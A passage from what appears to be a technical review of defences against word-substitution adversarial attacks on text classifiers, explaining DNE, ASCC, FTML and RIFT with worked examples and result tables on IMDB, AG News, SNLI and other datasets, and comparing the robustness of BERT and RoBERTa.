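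4. It trains the model on the virtual sentences from every step of this search, with the original label.
5. To classify a new text, it draws 16 virtual sentences, runs the model on each and averages the predictions.

With three search steps and up to four training points, DNE needs at most seven forward and backward passes per text, while ordinary training needs one. On IMDB, online training with BFF took about 270 times as long as ordinary training.

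Zhou and colleagues write that this training guarantees robustness throughout the hull "with high probability". They don't put a number on that probability, and they acknowledge that DNE provides no certified accuracy, unlike IBP.

### What the Dirichlet parameter controls

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Each word has a parameter α. A word's average weight is its own α divided by the sum of all the α values, so equal parameters give equal average weights. Their size determines how unevenly a single draw divides the weight. For m words with the same α, the standard deviation of each weight is

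```
sqrt( (1/m) · (1 − 1/m) / (m·α + 1) )
```

The table applies this to three words, whose average weight is always one third.

| α | Standard deviation | Draws that give one word over 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.085 | almost none |

When α is small, one word gets most of the weight in each average, so most virtual sentences resemble real substitutions. As α approaches zero, DNE picks a single word at random, and as α grows, every draw approaches the unweighted average of the vectors.

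The preprint used α = 0.1 on IMDB and 1.0 on the other datasets, while the published version used 1.0 throughout. With nine words and α = 1.0, the largest weight in a draw averages 31%, so most points lie well inside the hull and far from any actual word.

### Searching for a damaging mixture

A random mixture may be harmless, so DNE searches for more harmful ones. It searches over η, the logarithms of the weights, and turns them back into weights with a softmax. The softmax always produces non-negative weights that add up to one, so the search can't leave the hull.

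Both versions of the paper give this update, where p is the probability of the correct label and ε is the step size:

```
η  ←  η  −  ε · ‖ ∂ log p / ∂η ‖₂
```

The formula can't be right as printed. The norm ‖ ‖₂ is the length of the gradient, a single number, and subtracting the same number from every entry in η leaves the softmax unchanged. The weights would never move. A working update needs the gradient's direction, so Zhou and colleagues probably meant to divide the gradient by its length:

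```
η  ←  η  −  ε · g / ‖g‖₂        with  g = ∂ log p / ∂η
```

Suppose a word has two synonyms, A and B, and the first-order estimates of the loss are 0 for the original word, 1 for A and 2 for B. The current mixture has an estimated loss of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to each word's log-weight is that word's weight times the difference between its estimated loss and the mixture's.

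| | Original | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gradient divided by its length | −0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weight after a step of size 1 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The step raises the estimated loss from 0.50 to 0.87. B is the most damaging word, but its log-weight rises no faster than A's because B started with less weight. A word whose weight starts near zero has almost no gradient, however damaging it is. With a small α, most weights start near zero, so finding the worst synonym depends heavily on the random draws.

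Anyone implementing the corrected formula must also decide which weights to include when computing the length. Zhou and colleagues set ε to 10. If the length is computed from one word's weights, a step of that size almost completely removes the original word from the example, leaving A with 75% and B with 25%. If it is computed from all the weights in a 200-word text and the gradient is spread evenly, each word's part of the step is only about 0.7.

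### Why training includes synonyms of synonyms

When DNE classifies a text, it draws mixtures from the synonyms of the words it receives, and it cannot distinguish original words from an attacker's substitutions. In the earlier example of chained synonyms, "picture" links "film" to "photograph". If an attacker replaces "film" with "picture", DNE will mix "picture" with its own synonyms, including "photograph". Training only on mixtures of "film" and its direct synonyms would not include that combination.

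Zhou and colleagues therefore train on an expanded hull that also includes the synonyms of each synonym (second-hop neighbours). At test time, DNE uses a smaller hull that includes only direct synonyms. SAFER has a related problem, since its proof depends on how much the perturbation sets of two synonyms overlap.

DNE gives each second-hop neighbour a smaller α than a direct synonym to protect clean accuracy. The ratio between the two, λ, is at most 0.5. But second-hop neighbours can still receive most of the weight if there are many of them. Suppose a word has 8 direct synonyms and 30 second-hop neighbours. In the published version, α is 1.0 for the word and its direct synonyms and 0.5 for second-hop neighbours, which gives totals of 9 and 15. The second-hop neighbours then receive 62.5% of the weight on average, while the original word receives about 4%.

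DNE trains the classifier on the assumption that the original label is correct for all these mixtures. This is less certain for second-hop neighbours, since Jia and colleagues found that longer chains of synonyms can connect "good" to "terrible". DNE stops after two hops, but it may still teach the classifier to ignore some distinctions that matter.

### Moving the synonyms' vectors together

Training also updates the word vectors themselves. Each virtual vector v is a weighted average, so the gradient for each word's vector e_j is

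```
∂L/∂e_j  =  β_j · ∂L/∂v
```

Here β_j is the word's weight in the mixture. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, plain gradient descent would move all three vectors in the same direction, the first six times as far as the last. Other draws give the largest weight to other words, so over many draws the group tends to move together.

Ordinary adversarial training updates only the vector of the synonym that the attack chose. This can pull the synonym away from its neighbours and change the shape of the hull within which the model is supposed to be robust. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why certified methods keep word vectors fixed, which prevents the vectors from adapting to the task.

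### Averaging 16 predictions

DNE gives more weight to confident predictions when it averages the samples. For a sample whose most likely label is y, the weight is

```
w  =  sum over the other labels c of  ( p(y) − p(c) )^r        with r = 3
```

With two labels, a sample with predicted probabilities of 90% and 10% has a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512. A sample with 60% and 40% has a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008, 64 times smaller. One confident sample can therefore outweigh all the others. If the probability of "positive" is 90% for one sample and 40% for the other fifteen, a plain average is 43%, but DNE's weighted average is about 80%.

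With sixteen samples, DNE runs the model sixteen times per prediction. A machine that classifies 500 texts a second would classify about 31 with DNE, unless it has spare capacity to process the samples in parallel. Robustness tests also slow down, because an attack that makes 5,000 queries needs 80,000 model runs. SAFER needs even more computation because it uses 5,000 random versions of each text, according to Zhou and colleagues.

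### Results on three datasets

Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. They ran the genetic attack with and without the language-model filter, which removes substitutes that don't fit the context. The filter removes 65% of the candidates on average, so the unfiltered attack is the harder test. The table compares the two versions of the paper. Each pair of numbers gives the percent accuracy after ordinary training, then with DNE. "Genetic" means the unfiltered attack.

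| Data and model | Clean, 2020 | Genetic, 2020 | Clean, 2021 | PWWS, 2021 | Genetic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 89.9 / 86.6 | 0.4 / 77.2 | 90.2 / 84.5 | 1.1 / 81.1 | 0.0 / 79.0 |
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2 / 87.9 | 2.0 / 76.5 | 89.9 / 84.4 | 2.6 / 79.6 | 0.1 / 77.8 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.8 / 88.2 | 0.0 / 77.2 | 89.6 / 87.5 | 2.5 / 84.0 | 0.2 / 82.8 |
| AG News, bag of words | 89.4 / 87.8 | 17.2 / 85.9 | 90.6 / 89.5 | 63.8 / 89.1 | 25.7 / 88.7 |
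| AG News, CNN | 89.0 / 87.3 | 12.1 / 85.2 | 91.5 / 91.3 | 35.3 / 90.3 | 12.5 / 89.1 |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.5 / 91.9 | 9.8 / 89.5 | 92.2 / 92.0 | 48.8 / 91.2 | 11.9 / 89.4 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 80.4 / 79.8 | 6.6 / 71.5 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 24.4 / 76.3 | 8.3 / 71.5 |
| SNLI, attention model | 81.9 / 80.2 | 6.7 / 74.6 | 81.2 / 80.2 | 23.1 / 77.4 | 8.1 / 74.6 |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5 / 89.3 | 19.9 / 61.6 | 90.5 / 90.1 | 42.6 / 71.5 | 19.9 / 62.7 |

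The gains are large in every row. In the preprint, DNE raised the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2% and reduced its clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. An LSTM trained with IBP reached 64.3% accuracy under attack and 76.8% clean accuracy.

On IMDB, all three published models are more accurate than the preprint's under the unfiltered genetic attack but less accurate on clean text. Under PWWS, the bag-of-words model lost 0.9 points and the CNN lost 2.7, while the LSTM gained 1.7. The larger α and λ in the published version could explain most of these changes. They can't explain the differences on AG News, where the parameters stayed the same and the CNN gained about four points on both clean and attacked texts. The undefended CNN's clean accuracy on AG News also rose by 2.5 points, so something else in the setup probably changed.

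BERT has the highest clean accuracy on SNLI but the lowest accuracy under the genetic attack. The attack's success rate, calculated from the published figures, is about 30% against BERT, 10% against the bag-of-words model and 7% against the attention model. With the language-model filter, BERT's accuracy was 80.1%, so many successful attacks relied on words the filter would have removed. BERT also trained for only three epochs, which gave it few random draws per text. Mixing may also suit BERT less well, because a word and its synonym can have different numbers of word pieces.

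### Which parts of DNE matter

Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time from a CNN trained on IMDB and tested it on the validation set. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Without second-hop neighbours | −0.1 | −14.2 | −24.0 | −45.0 |
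| Without the gradient search | +1.6 | −7.8 | −19.8 | −34.6 |
| Without joint vector updates | 0.0 | −4.2 | −9.0 | −12.8 |
| One sample instead of 16 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −7.0 | −9.4 |

The second-hop neighbours and the gradient search each add only a little accuracy under PWWS, but much more under the unfiltered genetic attack. Removing both left 48.6% accuracy under PWWS and 17.0% under the unfiltered genetic attack. The PWWS loss of 32.8 points is larger than the two separate losses combined, which suggests that each component partly makes up for the absence of the other.

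The one-sample version still draws a random mixture for every word, so the ablation doesn't show how the trained network performs on ordinary word vectors, or how much of its measured robustness comes from noise that misleads the attack's search.

The published version repeats these numbers but states that all its experiments used α = 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for second-hop neighbours. The first row is identical to a preprint result for α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, so the ablation almost certainly used the older settings.

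The preprint also varied α and λ. The next table shows the results, with the ablation's result without second-hop neighbours added as the first row. The third column gives the second-hop neighbours' average share of the weight for the earlier example word, which has 8 direct synonyms and 30 second-hop neighbours.

| α | λ | Second-hop share | Clean | PWWS | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
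| 0.1 | none | 0% | 86.1 | 67.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 6% | 86.2 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 86.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 63% | 84.8 | 82.2 | 76.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 6% | 85.6 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 25% | 85.1 | 80.4 | 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 63% | 81.6 | 78.6 | 78.2 |

Even a very small λ recovers 38 of the 45 points that DNE loses without second-hop neighbours, without lowering clean accuracy. Compared with setting both parameters to 0.1, raising them to the highest values in the table adds only 2.8 points under the genetic attack and lowers clean accuracy by 4.6. For this CNN, the preprint's IMDB setting looks like the better choice.

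Zhou and colleagues tested whether mixing matters by replacing the random mixtures with single words, drawn from the set that includes second-hop neighbours, while keeping the adversarial training. Accuracy was 85.0% on clean texts, 75.8% under PWWS and 54.6% under the genetic attack. Sampling mixtures with α = 1.0 for every word gave 82.4%, 79.8% and 78.2%. Mixtures clearly did better under the genetic attack, but the comparison may exaggerate their value. When one word has a weight of one and the others have zero, the gradient for the log-weights is zero. Unless the experiment used a different update, the search couldn't have moved away from the starting word.

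### Dependence on a known substitution set

DNE needs a list of each word's synonyms before training. In the main experiments, it used the same sets as the attackers, based on the eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Li and colleagues point out that defenders can't normally know these sets because they don't control which synonyms an attacker uses. The expanded hull may cover some words outside the listed sets, and DNE outperformed ordinary adversarial training when TextFooler used its own synonyms.

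This dependence has also limited later testing. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) left DNE and ASCC out of its benchmark, which covers only defences that need no synonym lists and so extends easily to other language tasks. *S-GBT* (2026) compares its method with ASCC but not DNE.

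## ASCC: searching the convex hull for the worst case

Dong and colleagues proposed the defence Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) in 2021. Like DNE, it trains a classifier on mixtures of synonym vectors. DNE starts from random mixtures and improves them in three steps, while ASCC searches for ten steps and penalises mixtures that spread their weight over many words. ASCC classifies new texts from their ordinary word vectors, so random noise at test time can't explain its results under attack.

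### The search

Let v_1 to v_m be the vectors of the words in the substitution set at one position. ASCC gives each word an adjustable number ŵ_j, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights:

```
w_j      =  e^ŵ_j / (e^ŵ_1 + ... + e^ŵ_m)
mixture  =  w_1 · v_1  +  ...  +  w_m · v_m
```

As in DNE, the softmax keeps the mixture inside the convex hull. A search that adjusted the weights directly could make one of them negative, so it would need to project the weights back to the nearest valid values after each step, as TextGrad does with its probabilities.

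1. The model classifies the clean text.
2. ASCC replaces the vector at every position with a mixture, and the model classifies the result, x̂.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every ŵ in the text.
4. Adam, a standard optimiser, changes the inputs in the direction that raises the loss.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model trains on the clean text and the final mixtures.

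Unlike DNE's search, Adam divides each input's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. As a result, the input for a synonym with little weight moves about as far per step as the others, even though its gradient is small.

### The training objective

ASCC compares the model's predictions for the two versions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

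```
KL( p ‖ p̂ )  =  sum over labels c of  p(c) · ln( p(c) / p̂(c) )

search:     maximise over ŵ          β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) )  −  γ · H(w)
training:   minimise over θ and v    L(x)  +  β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) )
```

Here v stands for the word vectors and θ for the model's other parameters. H(w) is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The constants β and γ set the importance of the last two terms.

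| Term | Softmax inputs ŵ | Word vectors v | Other parameters θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the clean text | no effect | training lowers it | training lowers it |
| KL divergence | the search raises it | training lowers it | training lowers it |
| Entropy | the search lowers it | no effect | no effect |

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the clean text and 0.20 on the mixture. With two labels, the clean loss is 0.05 and the divergence is 1.34. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, set β to 10 when they trained BERT with ASCC on IMDB. The weighted divergence would then be 13.4, so training would concentrate almost entirely on making the two predictions agree.

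The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label, so if the model gives both versions the same probabilities, the divergence is zero even when the prediction is wrong, and only the clean loss corrects the mistake. TRADES splits its loss in the same way.

### Why the search penalises entropy

Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the weight. With three substitutes:

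| Softmax inputs | Weights | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.05, 0.91, 0.05 | 0.37 |
| (0, 6, 0) | 0.002, 0.995, 0.002 | 0.03 |

Lowering the entropy therefore brings the mixture closer to a real word. This matters because the most damaging point in the hull may not correspond to any text an attacker could write. Suppose two synonyms lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and the divergence at a point z is 1 − z². Both words give a divergence of 0, but an equal mixture gives 1. Without a penalty, the search would choose the mixture, and the model would learn to resist an input that no attacker could produce. The equal mixture has an entropy of 0.69, so with β = 1, any γ above about 1.44 makes a real word the better choice.

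If the penalty is too large, the search settles on a word too early. In the next example, B is the most damaging substitute, but A currently has the most weight. The last two columns show the gradient for each softmax input. We again set β = 1 and assume that the divergence of a mixture is the weighted average of its words' divergences.

| Substitute | Divergence | Current weight | Gradient, γ = 0 | Gradient, γ = 3 |
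|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.52 |

Without the penalty, the search raises B's input. With γ = 3, it lowers B's input and moves towards A, only because A already has the larger weight. The model then trains on a weaker example than the search could have found.

Dong and colleagues varied the weight of the entropy penalty in an ablation. A moderate penalty gave higher accuracy under attack than no penalty, but too large a penalty reduced it again.

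### Results on IMDB and SNLI

The table gives the accuracy in percent of an LSTM on IMDB.

| Training | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| First-order | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

ASCC's accuracy is 6.5 points higher than that of first-order training under the genetic attack and 10.4 points higher under PWWS, while its clean accuracy is only 0.7 points lower. The genetic attack succeeds on only about 4% of the reviews that the ASCC model classifies correctly before the attack, and PWWS on about 7%. Most of the model's errors under attack are therefore on reviews that it already misclassified, and it misclassifies more unaltered reviews than the ordinary LSTM does.

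ASCC gives no certificate, so a stronger search could find adversarial examples that both attacks missed.

Dong, Lin and colleagues later tested ASCC on SNLI with pretrained models. BERT's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 75.7% under the genetic attack and from 19.4% to 72.9% under PWWS. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 82.6% under the genetic attack and from 20.4% to 79.9% under PWWS. BERT's clean accuracy after ASCC training was 79.4%, about 11 points below the roughly 90% that other studies report for ordinary BERT.

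They estimate that an SNLI example has 6.5^4 allowed versions on average, or about 1,800, compared with 6^108 for an IMDB review. A tester could run a model on every allowed version of most SNLI examples and measure its worst-case accuracy exactly, instead of relying on two attacks.

### Robust word vectors

Like DNE, ASCC updates the word vectors. To measure how much this contributes, Dong and colleagues used the same frozen-vector test as for first-order training. An ordinary LSTM with frozen vectors from an ASCC-trained model was 73.4% accurate on IMDB under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one using GloVe, a standard set of pretrained word vectors.

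The full ASCC model scored 79.0%, so the vectors alone account for about 92% of the gain over frozen GloVe. This suggests that much of the LSTM's weakness lies in its first layer. The later layers can learn to react to the difference between "film" and "movie" if the two words have clearly different vectors. When the vectors are nearly identical, those layers receive almost the same input whichever word the attacker chooses, so they need no adversarial training of their own.

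Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, took this idea further. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), generates no adversarial examples. It trains the classifier on clean texts and adds a penalty based on distances between word vectors:

```
penalty for a word  =  (average distance to its synonyms)
                       +  a  −  (average distance to random words, each capped at a)
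```

Lowering the penalty pulls synonyms together and separates other words until they are a distance *a* apart. Clean accuracy was lowest without this separation, probably because words with several senses pulled unrelated groups together.

Yang and colleagues also retrained models with ASCC, so their study is a useful check on the original results. Each pair gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, in percent. The LSTM is bidirectional.

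| Model | Ordinary | ASCC | FTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.7 / 0.6 | 84.8 / 74.0 | 88.1 / 81.1 |
| LSTM | 89.1 / 0.2 | 84.3 / 74.2 | 87.2 / 79.0 |
| BERT | 92.4 / 16.6 | 81.3 / 65.1 | 91.3 / 81.2 |

The ASCC results for the LSTM are close to the original ones, with slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower accuracy under attack. FTML does better than ASCC on both measures for all three models, which supports the view that the word vectors are the main weakness. Robust vectors also work in other architectures. Under PWWS, an ordinary LSTM was 80.2% accurate with frozen vectors from an FTML-trained CNN, compared with 1.9% using GloVe vectors.

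FTML gives synonyms nearly identical vectors. After training, the average distance between "substantial" and its closest group of synonyms was 0.0004, compared with 3.85 for a group related to another sense of the word and 6.69 for an unrelated group. FTML therefore keeps some distinctions that the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) loses, but the classifier can hardly distinguish words within a group. If the substitution sets contain a wrong synonym, the mistake carries over to every later model that uses the robust vectors.

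### The cost for BERT

Dong and colleagues also applied ASCC to BERT on IMDB. Accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The ASCC-trained LSTM did better on both measures, so the larger model offered no advantage on this dataset.

The next table lists later results for BERT on IMDB, in percent.

| Source | Attack | Clean, ASCC | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, ASCC |
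|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Lin and colleagues | Genetic | 78.1 | 38.1 | 74.8 |
| Dong, Lin and colleagues | PWWS | 78.1 | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Genetic | 81.3 | 8.1 | 65.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | PWWS | 81.3 | 16.6 | 65.1 |
| *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* | TextFooler | 87.8 | 10.3 | 19.4 |

The accuracy of ordinary BERT varies by up to 30 points under attacks with the same name, so the size of ASCC's gain depends on the attack's settings. A more serious limit is that ASCC adds only 9 points against TextFooler, as the last row shows. TextFooler uses its own, longer lists of substitutes, many of which are probably outside the hulls that ASCC trained on. The model in that row also kept more clean accuracy, so its training may have put less weight on robustness.

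Some of the clean accuracy was lost because Dong, Lin and colleagues chose β and when to stop training based on accuracy under attack. They found that a larger β moved BERT's parameters further from their pretrained values. They attribute part of the loss to this forgetting of pretrained features, but their remedy raised clean accuracy on IMDB only from 78.1% to 78.4% at best.

A hull of input vectors may also suit BERT less well because BERT was pretrained only on the vectors of real word pieces. A weighted average of five words is a kind of input that none of its layers saw in pretraining. The LSTM and CNN, by contrast, train on mixtures and real words at the same time. The substitution sets also ignore context. BERT can often use context to distinguish the senses of a word, but ASCC trains it to give the same answer for synonyms of every sense.

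Synonyms that BERT splits into word pieces cause the same difficulty here as in first-order attacks. For FTML, Yang and colleagues solved this by adding whole words to BERT's vocabulary, with each word's vector starting as the average of its pieces' vectors. Covering the 50,000 most frequent words in IMDB increased the vocabulary from 30,522 to 59,734 entries. FTML's accuracy under PWWS was 81.2% with this vocabulary, compared with 64.7% with one that covered only the 30,000 most frequent words. The larger vocabulary hardly affected the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT. Incomplete coverage could therefore make any defence based on word vectors look much weaker on BERT than it is.

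BERT's weakness may still lie in its input layer. When Yang and colleagues froze FTML's vectors and fine-tuned the rest of BERT normally, it was 79.7% accurate under PWWS and 90.3% on clean reviews. With BERT's original vectors frozen instead, accuracy under PWWS was 22.0%. Changing the input vectors can therefore protect BERT with little loss of accuracy on clean reviews, and the larger loss with ASCC probably comes from training BERT on mixtures.

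The loss in clean accuracy was also much smaller on larger datasets. On Yelp-5, the classifier predicts a review's rating on a five-point scale. Each pair gives clean accuracy in percent after ordinary training, then after ASCC training.

| Data | Training texts | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89.7 / 84.8 | 89.1 / 84.3 | 92.4 / 81.3 |
| Yelp-5 | 640,000 | 62.7 / 58.9 | 64.8 / 59.9 | 65.7 / 63.4 |
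| Yahoo! Answers | 1,400,000 | 72.6 / 69.0 | 74.7 / 70.7 | 77.0 / 75.2 |

BERT's clean accuracy fell by 11.1 points on IMDB but only about 2 on the other datasets, where it lost less than either smaller network. Its accuracy under PWWS still rose from 2.4% to 50.0% on Yelp-5 and from 20.7% to 66.4% on Yahoo! Answers. More training texts may help BERT adapt to mixtures without overfitting. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's clean accuracy also seems to have dropped sharply on SNLI, which has over half a million examples.

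### Training time

Ten search steps need ten forward and backward passes. If each counts as three model runs, the search takes 30 runs per text. Training on both versions of the text adds six, for a total of 36, which is 12 times the 3 runs of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues found that ASCC took 6 to 12 times as long as ordinary training on Yelp-5 and Yahoo! Answers.

For BERT on IMDB, an epoch took 100 minutes with ASCC, 11 with ordinary training and 12 with FTML. On Yahoo! Answers, an ASCC epoch took 2,523 minutes, or about 42 hours, so five epochs would take nearly nine days. ASCC still takes far less time than online training with BFF, and its training time doesn't depend on how many queries an attack needs to succeed.

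### ASCC as a baseline in recent papers

ASCC still appears in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, but not always with new test results. The Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) paper, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, and its successor *S-GBT* list results for ordinary training, IBP, ATFL, SEM and ASCC on CNNs and LSTMs. These results all match those in Yang and colleagues' 2022 study to the last decimal, so they almost certainly come from it. The new defences may therefore have been tested on different texts and with different attack settings from the old ones.

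SEM's low accuracy with a CNN on IMDB in the GBM paper is therefore also more likely due to larger substitution sets than to a switch to WordNet. Yang and colleagues allow up to eight synonyms per word instead of four, and they attribute their lower results for SEM on BERT to this increase.

Comparing ASCC with *S-GBT* also requires the earlier conversion to accuracy over all test texts. After this conversion, ASCC scores higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack. On IMDB with a CNN under PWWS, for example, ASCC scores 74.0% and S-GBT scores 63.8%.

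## How pretraining and model size affect robustness

After ASCC training, a small LSTM did better than BERT on both clean and altered IMDB reviews, even though BERT's pretraining normally helps on unaltered text. Pretraining might still make an undefended model harder to fool, and adversarial training might then remove that advantage. A larger pretrained model might keep more of it. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a model that starts out more robust than another can end up less robust after the same defence.

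### Undefended models with and without pretraining

Several of the defence studies described earlier include attacks on both BERT and small networks whose only pretraining was in their word vectors. BERT has higher clean accuracy, so its accuracy under attack is also higher even when attacks succeed equally often. The table converts the results to attack success rates to remove this effect.

| Study | Data | Attack | Small networks | BERT |
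|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (SEM) | IMDB | PWWS | CNN 95.0%, LSTM 97.5% | 55.9% |
| Wang (SEM) | Yahoo! Answers | PWWS | CNN 84.9%, LSTM 70.5% | 55.9% |
| Yang (FTML) | IMDB | PWWS | CNN 99.3%, LSTM 99.8% | 82.0% |
| Zhou (DNE) | SNLI | PWWS | bag of words 69.8%, attention 71.6% | 52.9% |
| Zhou (DNE) | SNLI | Genetic, unfiltered | bag of words 89.7%, attention 90.0% | 78.0% |

BERT is harder to fool than the better of the two small networks in every row, by 12 to 39 points, but each attack still fools it on more than half of the texts. Pretraining probably helps because it shows the model many more uses of uncommon synonyms than a labelled training set contains. In the earlier worked example, the classifier failed on "touching" and "splendid" because it had rarely seen them.

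None of these studies isolates the effect of pretraining, though, because BERT is also much larger than the other networks, has a different architecture and splits rare words into pieces. A cleaner test would train the same architecture twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones.

### BERT against RoBERTa

RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but more extensive pretraining, so comparing the two comes closer to such a test. Yoo and Qi attacked undefended versions of both. The first number in each pair is the attack success rate in percent against BERT, and the second is the rate against RoBERTa.

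| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 / 34.3 | 20.9 / 18.6 | 25.4 / 19.9 | 53.3 / 48.4 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 / 81.5 | 37.7 / 40.9 | 47.1 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 78.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 95.2 | 91.6 / 94.4 | 55.9 / 74.5 | 97.5 / 96.7 |
| PWWS | 87.5 / 96.6 | 82.1 / 83.8 | 67.9 / 77.9 | 98.5 / 98.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 / 65.5 | 52.6 / 56.4 | 37.8 / 44.4 | 76.7 / 75.6 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 / 34.8 | 81.6 / 88.0 | 40.3 / 35.7 | 92.1 / 90.6 |

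Whether RoBERTa or BERT is more robust depends on the attack. RoBERTa resists A2T better on all four datasets, but BERT does better in 14 of the 24 comparisons overall. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy is 62.6% under A2T, compared with 53.7% for BERT. Under TextFooler, RoBERTa's accuracy is 4.6% and BERT's is 14.1%.

Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa looks less robust than BERT under A2T-MLM because that attack often changes a text's meaning. RoBERTa may correctly give the altered text a new label and be marked wrong, while BERT misses the change and appears robust. This explanation fits TextFooler on IMDB less well, because Mozes and colleagues found that readers kept the original label for 93% of the altered reviews.

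The limits on each attack may also explain the difference. A2T can change at most 10% of the words and replaces them only with close synonyms, while TextFooler has no such cap. RoBERTa may tolerate a few close synonyms better than BERT and still fail when the attacker can change more words. A2T's gradient ranking is less likely to be the cause, because A2T-MLM ranks words the same way and is more successful against RoBERTa.

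More pretraining doesn't reliably protect a model from word substitution. Studies can rank BERT and RoBERTa differently even when their attacks have the same name. In experiments by Dong, Lin and colleagues, RoBERTa was 45.6% accurate on IMDB under PWWS and BERT 40.7%, the reverse of Yoo and Qi's ranking. The Dong and Lin version of PWWS drew its synonyms from the genetic attack's substitution sets instead of WordNet. Across random seeds, the accuracy of Si and colleagues' undefended RoBERTa models under PWWS ranged from 16.0% to 27.5%, a wider spread than many of the differences between BERT and RoBERTa.

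### What adversarial fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Fine-tuning adjusts pretrained weights for a new task. Dong, Lin and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights too far, because the altered inputs differ from the pretraining text and training often takes several times as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning. The model may then lose general knowledge of language that would have helped it classify both clean and altered texts, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

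Dong, Lin and colleagues' evidence is the distance between BERT's current weights and its pretrained ones. On IMDB, this distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning and ended up larger when they emphasized robustness more. But it doesn't show what the model forgot, because a network's weights can change considerably without much effect on the features it computes. The researchers themselves call the distance an imperfect measure.

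If distance from the pretrained weights were itself the problem, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values should help. Two methods of doing this each changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point when added to ASCC with BERT on IMDB. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights changed accuracy from 74.8% to 73.9% under the genetic attack and from 68.3% to 69.1% under PWWS. Mixout, which resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values at each training step, gave 75.4% and 68.8%. So either forgetting does little harm, or staying close to the pretrained weights is a poor way to prevent it.

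### How RIFT preserves features

Dong, Lin and colleagues' method, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), tries to preserve the pretrained model's features instead of its weights. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Let T be the features that the copy computes for a text, S the features from the model in training, and Y the correct label. RIFT aims to

```
maximise   I(S; Y, T)  =  I(S; Y)  +  I(S; T | Y)
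```

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that retain the pretrained model's information about a text beyond its label, such as what a favourable review praises.

Neither term is easy to compute, so RIFT uses the ordinary classification loss for the first and a contrastive estimate for the second. This estimate tests whether the model's features can be used to identify the matching pretrained features among several candidates.

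1. RIFT takes N training texts with the same label.
2. The frozen copy computes features t₁ to t_N for the clean texts.
3. ASCC's search alters each text, and the model in training computes features ŝ₁ to ŝ_N for the altered versions.
4. RIFT scores every ŝ against every t and trains the model to give the highest score to the pair that comes from the same text.

```
L_info   =  average over i of   −ln( e^f(ŝ_i, t_i)  /  sum over j of e^f(ŝ_i, t_j) )
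I(Ŝ; T | Y)  ≥  ln N − L_info
```

Small trainable networks transform the two feature vectors, and the score f is the cosine similarity of the transformed vectors, divided by 0.2. Lowering L_info raises the lower bound on the mutual information.

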